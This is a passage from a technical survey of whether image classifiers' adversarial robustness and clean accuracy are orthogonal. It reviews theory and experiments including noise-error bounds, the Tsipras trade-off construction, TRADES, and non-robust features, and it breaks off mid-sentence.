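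These regions show what the geometry of the data permits, but not that any training method can find such a classifier, and Prescott and colleagues did not train one. The regions still rule out the simplest version of the argument, that a 5% error rate on photographs makes adversarial examples inevitable. The sphere bound also probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

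### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The second paper, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoids the problem of how photographs are distributed by starting from a single image. Nicolas Ford and three co-authors added Gaussian noise, which shifts every brightness value by an independent random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then asked how often the classifier gets the noisy versions wrong and what that implies about the nearest error. The answer takes four steps:

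1. Assume that the decision boundary near the image is flat and lies at distance $d$, with errors everywhere beyond it. The errors then fill a half-space.
2. The noise moves the image in all $n$ dimensions, but only movement straight towards the boundary matters. In that direction, as in any other, the movement is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. A noisy image is an error if this movement exceeds $d$. The error rate in noise is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.
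4. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The number of dimensions, $n$, has dropped out of the formula, but it still affects how far the noisy images are from the original. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 388σ for an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | How many times further away a typical noisy image is |
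|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 303 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 104 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

Suppose σ is a tenth of the brightness range, which makes the noise plainly visible, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong. The nearest error is then at a Euclidean distance of 0.23. Spread evenly over the image, that distance changes each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015) had already shown that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its robustness to attack by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$.

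The formula makes robustness depend entirely on the error rate in noise, but a large reduction in that rate can improve robustness very little. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold improvement, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Halving the error rate helps more when errors are common. Going from 20% to 10% increases the distance by about half, whereas going from 0.01% to 0.005% increases it by 5%. Even a classifier that almost never fails in noise would have an error dozens of times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

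Real classifiers are far less reliable than that. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and his co-authors trained on images with added noise (σ = 0.15) still misclassified 22.5% of test images with the same noise.

### How well the formula fits real networks

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

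The formula can fit individual images less well. An ImageNet classifier answered "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda. The formula predicts a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the classifier would label 38% of the noisy pandas as indris.

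For noisy images, part of the argument holds without assuming that the decision boundary is flat. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, if a classifier has error rate $\mu$ in noise, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This bound doesn't apply to the clean image at the centre of the noise. Noisy versions typically lie about 388σ from the clean image. A classifier that was right everywhere within that distance and wrong everywhere beyond it would fail on about half of them, yet the clean image would be 388σ from the nearest error.

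One well-known network is an exception, because it became more robust to a particular attack but less accurate in noise. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstands changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range on most images, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 is 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. It appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. If it rounds at the midpoint, a change of 0.3 cannot flip a fully black or white pixel, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 flips almost 5% of such pixels, or about 37 in an image of 784 pixels.

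Adversarial training and training on noise each improved both performance in noise and the distance to an error, but noise training did more for the former and adversarial training did more for the latter. The network that performed best in noise was therefore not the most robust, so robustness is not just a matter of error in noise. The link was still strong enough for a simple noise test to be useful. It would have exposed several published defences that had only made the attack's search harder, because they brought no improvement in noise.

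Sutton, Zhou and colleagues later measured the gap between random and adversarial changes directly in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). A simple attack fooled a standard ImageNet network, ResNet50, on 94.2% of images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes up to ten times as large as the successful attack. At least one random change fooled the network on only 2.5% of these images.

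A flat boundary would predict far fewer still. Sutton and colleagues proved that a random change drawn from a ball of radius $\delta$ crosses a flat boundary at distance $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

With $\delta = 10\varepsilon$ and 150,528 inputs, this is below $10^{-328}$. The difference most likely arises because their attack searched in only one direction per image and so missed closer errors. A flat boundary would produce one failure in 2,000 tries only if the nearest error were about 12 times closer than the one the attack found. A boundary that curves around the image could also produce more failures than a flat one.

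Sutton and colleagues also found that training on noise hardly reduced vulnerability on CIFAR-10 and greatly reduced accuracy, a less encouraging result than Ford's. The way they measured vulnerability may explain part of the difference. They counted an image as vulnerable if any change up to a Euclidean length of 5 fooled the network, while successful attacks on their standard networks averaged around 1. Noise training could therefore have moved errors considerably further from the images without changing the count.

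Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, reported that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent, the opposite of Ford's conclusion on the wider question. But Gaussian noise was only one of the ten perturbations they tested, and the half-space argument does not cover rotations, colour changes and some of the others.

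### Error in noise is not error on clean images

The half-space formula uses the error rate on noisy images, while the line that Su and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models uses the error rate on clean ones. These error rates can move in opposite directions. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noise, its accuracy on noisy images rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over five noise levels, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2%.

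Their argument therefore counts mainly against "orthogonal" in the sense of *measuring a different property*. Robustness would still be *separately improvable* from clean accuracy, and the two could also be *uncorrelated across models*.

### Mistakes that could occur naturally

On the spheres, the attack could produce only points that might have appeared in the data. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. This part is often called the data manifold, and an attack on a photograph can leave it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether this difference matters in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*.

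They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, moving, scaling, rotating and slanting each letter at random. Because they knew exactly how each image was made, they could attack it in two ways. The regular attack changed pixels by up to 0.3 of the brightness range. The on-manifold attack changed only the letter's position, size, rotation and slant, so the result stayed on the manifold, the set of images the generator could produce. They repeated the experiment on handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and faces, using image-generating neural networks to approximate the manifold.

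Stutz and colleagues kept the network's design fixed and varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. This avoids a weakness of comparisons like the one by Su and colleagues, where architecture and training differ along with accuracy. As test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the regular attack barely changed. The regular adversarial examples left the manifold almost at a right angle.

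This helps explain the result on the spheres. The inner sphere occupies 499 of the 500 dimensions and the attack never left it, so its adversarial examples were on-manifold, and such examples behave like ordinary errors. In the font experiment, a letter has 784 pixels but depends on only its font and a handful of other settings, so the test data don't vary in hundreds of directions, and test error reveals little about errors in those directions.

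One objection is that a budget of 0.3 is so large that undefended networks may fail almost regardless of their accuracy, which would hide any link between accuracy and robustness. Stutz and colleagues partly answered this by measuring the average size of successful changes on the face images, and reached the same conclusion. They also found that adversarial training on the letters could match the accuracy of ordinary training if it had 1.5 to 2 times as much data, so the loss of accuracy there came from limited data and was not an unavoidable result of robustness.

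The distinction is harder to apply to real photographs, because nobody knows their manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, used an image generator to approximate it for CIFAR-10 and trained networks against each kind of attack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under on-manifold attack |
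|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Against PGD | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Against on-manifold attack | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| Against both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |

Protection against one attack gave almost no protection against the other, which supports the view that they exploit different weaknesses. But the on-manifold attack was at least as effective as PGD against the ordinary network, so an attack can fool a classifier without leaving the manifold. The two columns are not strictly comparable, since the generator can change an image by much more than 8/255. In a fairer test with equal Euclidean budgets, Xiao and colleagues restricted the attacker to 500 directions. Accuracy fell to 12% with the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, and to 22% with the 500 in which they vary least.

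The results also complicate the claim that on-manifold robustness is simply good generalisation, which implies that training for it should raise clean accuracy. Such training did so in the font experiment and on ImageNet (from 74.7% to 78.1%), but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 points. Perhaps the CIFAR-10 generator produced images too unlike real photographs, since Stutz and colleagues had found that the benefit shrinks as the approximation of the manifold gets worse.

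## A simple distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

On the two spheres, a network could become much more robust only by making fewer errors. Tsipras and colleagues constructed artificial data on which a classifier above a certain accuracy can become more accurate only by giving up robustness. They proved this for every possible classifier, so more training data would not remove the conflict.

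### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features, the numbers from which a classifier has to work out the label. The first feature is strong. It equals the label with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

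$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 weak features divides the noise by √10,000, or 100, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.01 around a mean of 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses it is right about 99.9% of the time.

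Now let an attacker change each feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 against the label shifts the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 is tiny compared with the noise in each weak feature, which has a standard deviation of 1. It is far too small to change the sign of the strong feature, so the classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

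### Why no classifier escapes

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof uses only the attack just described:

1. Call a clean input "agreeing" if its strong feature matches the label (95% of inputs) and "conflicting" if it does not (5%). The weak features lean towards the label in both.
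2. The attack makes the weak features lean the other way. An agreeing input with label +1 then has a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of −1, which makes it indistinguishable from a clean conflicting input with label −1.
3. The classifier can therefore be right on attacked agreeing inputs only as often as it is wrong on clean conflicting ones. In the same way, it can be right on attacked conflicting inputs only as often as it is wrong on clean agreeing ones.
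4. Errors on conflicting inputs are the cheapest way to gain robustness, because these inputs are rare. One percentage point of clean error is enough to get a fifth of them wrong, and that makes the classifier right on a fifth of the attacked agreeing inputs, which are 19% of all inputs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
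| Any classifier with 1% clean error | 99% | at most 19% |
| Any classifier with 4% clean error | 96% | at most 76% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The conflict depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.01, the average of the weak features would still have the right sign for 97.7% of attacked inputs.

Ordinary training produces a classifier like the most fragile ones in the table. For slightly more informative weak features ($\eta = 0.04$), Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained version gives the weak features no weight and scores 95% on both.

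### What the conflict would mean for orthogonality

If photographs resembled these data, accuracy and robustness would not be orthogonal in the sense of *uncorrelated across models*. The ceiling on robust accuracy falls from 95% to zero as clean accuracy rises from 95% to 100%, so higher accuracy would predict lower robustness among very accurate models. The two would also not be *separately improvable* in that range. But the example supports the view that robustness is *measuring a different property* from accuracy. Two classifiers only five points apart in accuracy rely on entirely different features, and attacking them reveals which features each one uses.

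The theorem does not force a conflict between accuracy and robustness below 95% clean accuracy, so the two could be positively correlated across a broad mix of good and bad models, even on these data.

Like the alternating intervals of Zhang and colleagues, these data fit the definition of an adversarial example only loosely. After an attack on an agreeing input, the most accurate classifier possible would rightly give it the other label, and the original label counts as correct only by stipulation. For photographs, people decide the correct label, and a change they cannot see does not alter their judgment. The example therefore applies to photographs only if they contain many faint patterns that predict the label and that people ignore, which is what Ilyas and colleagues set out to test.

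Tsipras and colleagues found some sign of this in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only faintly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on just the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier that was more robust than the adversarially trained one. But linear classifiers of digits differ greatly from deep networks that classify photographs. In 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* still used the construction to illustrate the trade-off, but claimed only that "there are distributions" where one exists.

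### TRADES, a dial between the two

Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a training method. They started from their division of robust error into natural error and boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. The formula does not imply a conflict, since both terms could be zero. But it suggests giving each its own term in training. For two classes, their method, TRADES, looks for the classifier that minimises

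$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(X)$ is a score whose sign is the classifier's answer, $Y$ is the label, and $\phi$ is a loss that is low when the number in brackets is large and positive. The first term is low when the answer is right. The second is low when the answer stays the same throughout the budget, whether or not it is right. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues designed it compares the answer on an attacked image with the correct label, whereas the second term of TRADES compares it with the answer on the clean image. Raising $1/\lambda$ gives stability more weight:

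| $1/\lambda$ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Digits, clean | Digits, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, raising robust accuracy by 24 points lowered clean accuracy by almost 10 points. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point, perhaps because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggested. These figures describe one method with a fixed network and training set, so they are not evidence that a better method would face the same trade-off.

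### Are real classes far enough apart?

The most direct reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that real images differ from their data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images of different classes, defined as the largest difference in any brightness value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels were 54/255 apart, almost seven times the usual limit on adversarial changes of 8/255. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 24/255 after they excluded three faulty images.

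Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the class with the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes an image by less than $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 27/255. They concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic".

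That conclusion is too strong, because the data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two of their inputs differ in 10,000 noisy features, and the distance counts only the largest difference, so in a sample of 50,000 inputs, the chance that any two with opposite labels are within 4 of each other is less than one in a billion. The sample would therefore look separated by more than 60 times the budget of 0.06, even though no classifier for these data can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. The theorem requires separation between all the images that could occur, and a finite sample is weak evidence of that when there are many features. Yang and colleagues acknowledged the difference between sample and distribution but still expected both high accuracy and high robustness on the test sets.

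They also objected that the trade-off theorem requires a budget of at least $2\eta$, while real budgets are far smaller than the distance between classes. This compares two different quantities. In the theorem, $2\eta$ is the difference between the two classes' averages on one weak feature, which can be tiny even when individual inputs are far apart.

Human vision is a better argument that an accurate and robust classifier exists. People recognise objects in photographs and are not fooled by changes they can't see. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models also use brittle features that people ignore. The disagreement may therefore concern only the last few points of accuracy, which people might not reach either. Even if such a classifier exists, it may be hard to learn from data. *Intriguing Properties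 of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of artificial tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn. It argues that neither fact guarantees that a robust classifier can be learned.

Yang and colleagues' experiments give stronger evidence than the distances they measured. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of the training set. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The two accuracies could not both have risen if the network had already been at an unavoidable limit. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 43.5% on test images, so much of the robustness it learned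 did not carry over to new images.

### How much more data robustness needs

A large gap between training and test results often means the training set is too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one, even on a task where a classifier can be both.

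In their model, each class is a cloud of points around a centre, and the two centres are mirror images of each other. Suppose each centre consists of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, and every example adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each number. A linear classifier can then use a single labelled example as its weights (with the signs reversed if the label is −1) and achieve clean accuracy above 99.9%. Most of the individual weights are badly off, but their errors largely cancel out. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can exploit all the errors at once and cut accuracy to roughly 50%. Averaging four examples to get the weights raises accuracy under this attack to about 99.9%.

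The number of examples grows with the number of features $d$. If the noise grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one example remains enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack. After so few examples, the best available estimate of a centre is very small in each feature, and an attacker can subtract it from an input without exceeding the budget. What remains looks the same for both classes.

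How much extra training data robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose features are all exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be accurate and robust after training on one example. Adding a similar step to neural networks greatly reduced the data they needed for robustness on images of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

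On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did. Between those two sizes, robust accuracy measured progress that clean accuracy no longer did, much as Carlini and colleagues claimed a year later.

### When correct examples make a model less accurate

Too little data can also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) showed that adding correctly labeled examples to a small training set can make a model less accurate, even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

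The effect appears with only three inputs. Suppose the output always equals the first input, and the training set contains one example, (0, 0, 1) with output 0. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 0). Now add the correct example (1, 1, 0) with output 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0). The first weight moves closer to its true value of 1, but the second moves away from its true value of 0. If the second input varies much more than the first in the test data, the change in the second weight adds more error than the change in the first removes. With variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

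More information about how the inputs vary can prevent this, and it doesn't require labels. Raghunathan and colleagues used a method called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images.
2. Use that model to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

For linear problems like the one above, they proved that with unlimited unlabelled data the final model has no more clean error than the ordinary one, and that attacks add nothing to its error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

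| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Unlabelled images improved both accuracy and robustness for both robust methods, so part of the original trade-off came from a shortage of data. Ordinary training also benefits from the extra images. When both use them, ordinary training reaches 96.4% clean accuracy and adversarial training reaches 91.8%, which narrows the gap from 7.9 points to 4.6. Either half a million images were too few to close it, or part of the trade-off has a cause other than a shortage of data.

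Experiments on training set size seem to disagree. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues reported that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly for digits, and began to hurt it as the training set grew. Both patterns may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Min and co-authors, who proved for a simple model that, with a small perturbation budget, the drop first grows with more data and then shrinks to zero. If the budget is large enough to change the correct answer, the drop remains even with infinite data.

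### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Schmidt and colleagues compared accuracy and robustness on the same data, but learning theorists more often ask how many examples guarantee a good classifier whatever the data look like. The answer depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a given type of classifier can label a set of points. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (February 2025) still described the known limits for robust learning as exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduced the requirement to linear by using bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their answers. A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proved that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than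 ordinary learning.

This is consistent with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. A linear classifier with 10,000 weights has a VC dimension of 10,000, so a guarantee for all possible data takes thousands of examples even for accuracy alone. The clouds of points above are unusually easy data, which need one example for accuracy and a handful for robustness. Robustness on a particular task can still take many more examples than accuracy on that task, but it never takes many more than accuracy on the hardest task. The new theorem also doesn't remove the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Where no classifier is both accurate and robust, the theorem guarantees only a classifier that comes close to the most robust one available.

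Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, asked how far adversarial training moves the decision boundary from that of the most accurate classifier possible. If the classifier can take any shape and the data vary smoothly enough, the distance is at most

$$C\varepsilon\ \text{ for a smooth boundary, or }\ C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for one with corners}$$

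The accuracy lost to robustness therefore vanishes as the budget shrinks. Morris and colleagues contrasted this with earlier trade-offs, which they attributed to classifiers that were too simple. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers, though Morris and colleagues described it as a result about linear ones. The two results are compatible because the strong feature takes only two values, so it does not vary smoothly, and because $C$ typically grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features, even a budget of 0.06 can leave the limit too loose to be useful. The version for finite data is even further from practice, since it would require more than $10^{6900}$ examples for images of CIFAR-10's size and a budget of 8/255.

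Another result from October 2026 supports a lasting trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify points from overlapping clouds. Except in a special case, adversarial training leaves their clean error above the minimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The conflict caused by overlapping classes therefore persists, whereas the one Raghunathan and colleagues described disappears with enough data.

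Training can produce fragile models even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict in the data. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) reviews proofs that gradient descent, the usual training method for networks, can settle on an accurate but fragile classifier even though a robust one exists. This can happen when training averages many predictive directions into one, much like the average of the 10,000 weak features. In such cases robustness would be *separately improvable*, but better accuracy scores would give developers no reason to look for the robust classifier.

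## Classifiers trained only on adversarial patterns

Ilyas and colleagues searched real photographs for the kind of faint but predictive patterns that Tsipras and colleagues had built into artificial data. They altered CIFAR-10 so that a new network would have mainly one kind of pattern to learn from, either patterns that withstand small changes to the image or patterns that don't.

### What counts as a non-robust feature

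They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. One feature might measure how furry an animal looks, while another might be a calculation on pixel values that means nothing to a person. They scaled every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the definitions are:

- A feature is *useful* if $\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
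- A feature is *robust* if it stays useful under the worst permitted change, so that $\mathbb{E}[\,\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\,]\ge\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$.
- A useful feature is *non-robust* if an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label, so that no $\gamma\ge 0$ meets the condition for robustness.

In Tsipras and colleagues' data, the average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.95 and the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, but an attack with a budget of 0.06 changes these figures to −0.95 and 0.84. Ordinary training lowers the loss using whatever predicts the label, so nothing in it discourages reliance on the brittle average.

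### Filtering out the non-robust features

Nobody can delete a feature from a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Their budget limited the Euclidean length of a change to 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 2.3 brightness steps per value. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train a network adversarially. Its second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, which are the features this network uses.
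2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and a starting image picked at random from the training set, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the starting image by gradient descent until the network's list of numbers nearly matches the list for the dog.
4. Label the result "dog", and repeat this for the whole training set.
5. Train a new network on the filtered images in the ordinary way and test it on the original test set.

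Patterns that the adversarially trained network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image. They would then be unrelated to the new label, so learning them would not help the new network predict it. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
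|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The two networks trained on filtered images differ by about two percentage points in clean accuracy, but one withstands the smaller attack on almost half the test images and the other on hardly any. Neither was trained on attacked images. Different patterns predicted the labels in their training sets, which gives us an independent reason to think the networks use different features. This strongly supports the claim that robustness is orthogonal to accuracy in the sense of *measuring a different property*.

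The new network gained only part of the robustness of the adversarially trained network, which had a robust accuracy of 82.5%. Some of the loss comes from the filtered images looking unnatural. In the version that started from random noise, the new network's robust accuracy was 62.5% on filtered test images and 48.3% on ordinary ones. The 48.3% held up under 2,500 steps of PGD, so a weak attack probably doesn't explain it.

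### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment removed the link between the labels and what people see:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Give each training image the next class on the list as its target, so that dogs get "frog" and frogs get "horse".
3. Run 100 steps of PGD on each image, within the budget of 0.5, to make the network assign it to the target class.
4. Replace the correct label with the target. A picture that still looks like a dog now has the label "frog".
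5. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

Every label in this training set looks wrong to a person. The new network still scored 43.7% on the test set. Guessing would score 10%, and a network that had learned what people see would score 0%, because it would call dogs frogs. In training, almost nothing connected the label "frog" with real frogs except changes too small to notice, so those changes must have contained something that also occurs in natural photographs of frogs.

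When Ilyas and colleagues picked the target classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, the scores were 64.4% with shifted labels and 87.9% with random ones.

The CIFAR-10 network trained on the shifted set could predict labels from either the visible objects or the tiny changes, and it relied more on the changes. It gave the correct label on 43.7% of test images and the shifted label on 16.2%. When the changes were computed against an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label on 5.8% and the shifted label on 65.5%. An adversarially trained network makes little use of non-robust features, so attacks on it add few of them to the image, and the visible object is then the best predictor of the label.

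Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by adversarial examples from the original network. If similar designs pick up similar non-robust features, that could explain why Su and colleagues found that most examples transferred only within a family of designs.

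### What test accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually say a model generalises well if it is accurate on new data from the same source as its training data. A network can meet this standard by relying on patterns people do not use, because these patterns also predict the labels in the test set. They still predict labels when the source changes modestly. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected separately, the networks trained on relabelled images scored 44% when the training labels were shifted and 55% when they were random.

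We therefore can't infer from clean accuracy which patterns a model relies on. A model with high robust accuracy, however, does not depend much on features that the permitted changes can reverse. A model with low robust accuracy may rely on such features, or it may be fragile for some other reason.

Ilyas and colleagues criticised the view that researchers can pursue robustness and accuracy separately, and argued that vulnerability follows directly from training for accuracy alone. A model that gives up useful features has less information. That fits the drop in clean accuracy from 95.3% to 90.8%, and would help explain why robust learning needs more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues had proved for their model. But the drop is not inevitable in every setting, since Ilyas and colleagues also described artificial data where ordinary training picks up a non-robust feature even though another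 classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Leaks, copies and bugs

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, along with the authors' replies. Two of the comments offered other explanations for how a network could learn from wrong labels.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the attacks also add faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially unrelated to the new label, so moving it 0.1 towards that label creates a weak but real correlation. Goh found that robust features could explain an accuracy of at least 23.5%, out of 88%, with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had designed the shifted labels to exclude this. With shifted labels,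 a cat labelled "dog" has a value of 0.9 after the attack, so the feature still strongly indicates a cat, contrary to the label. The reply works for the 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels, but the 63.3% with random labels probably overstates what non-robust features can do alone.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be copying weights. It can copy features, but it would then do well on natural images only if those features were useful there, as they had argued.

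The most important comment was *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). It described an attack on one network that simultaneously keeps ten other networks, trained on the same task, giving the correct answer. The aim was to fool the target network without adding any pattern that the others would recognise as evidence for the wrong class. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels:

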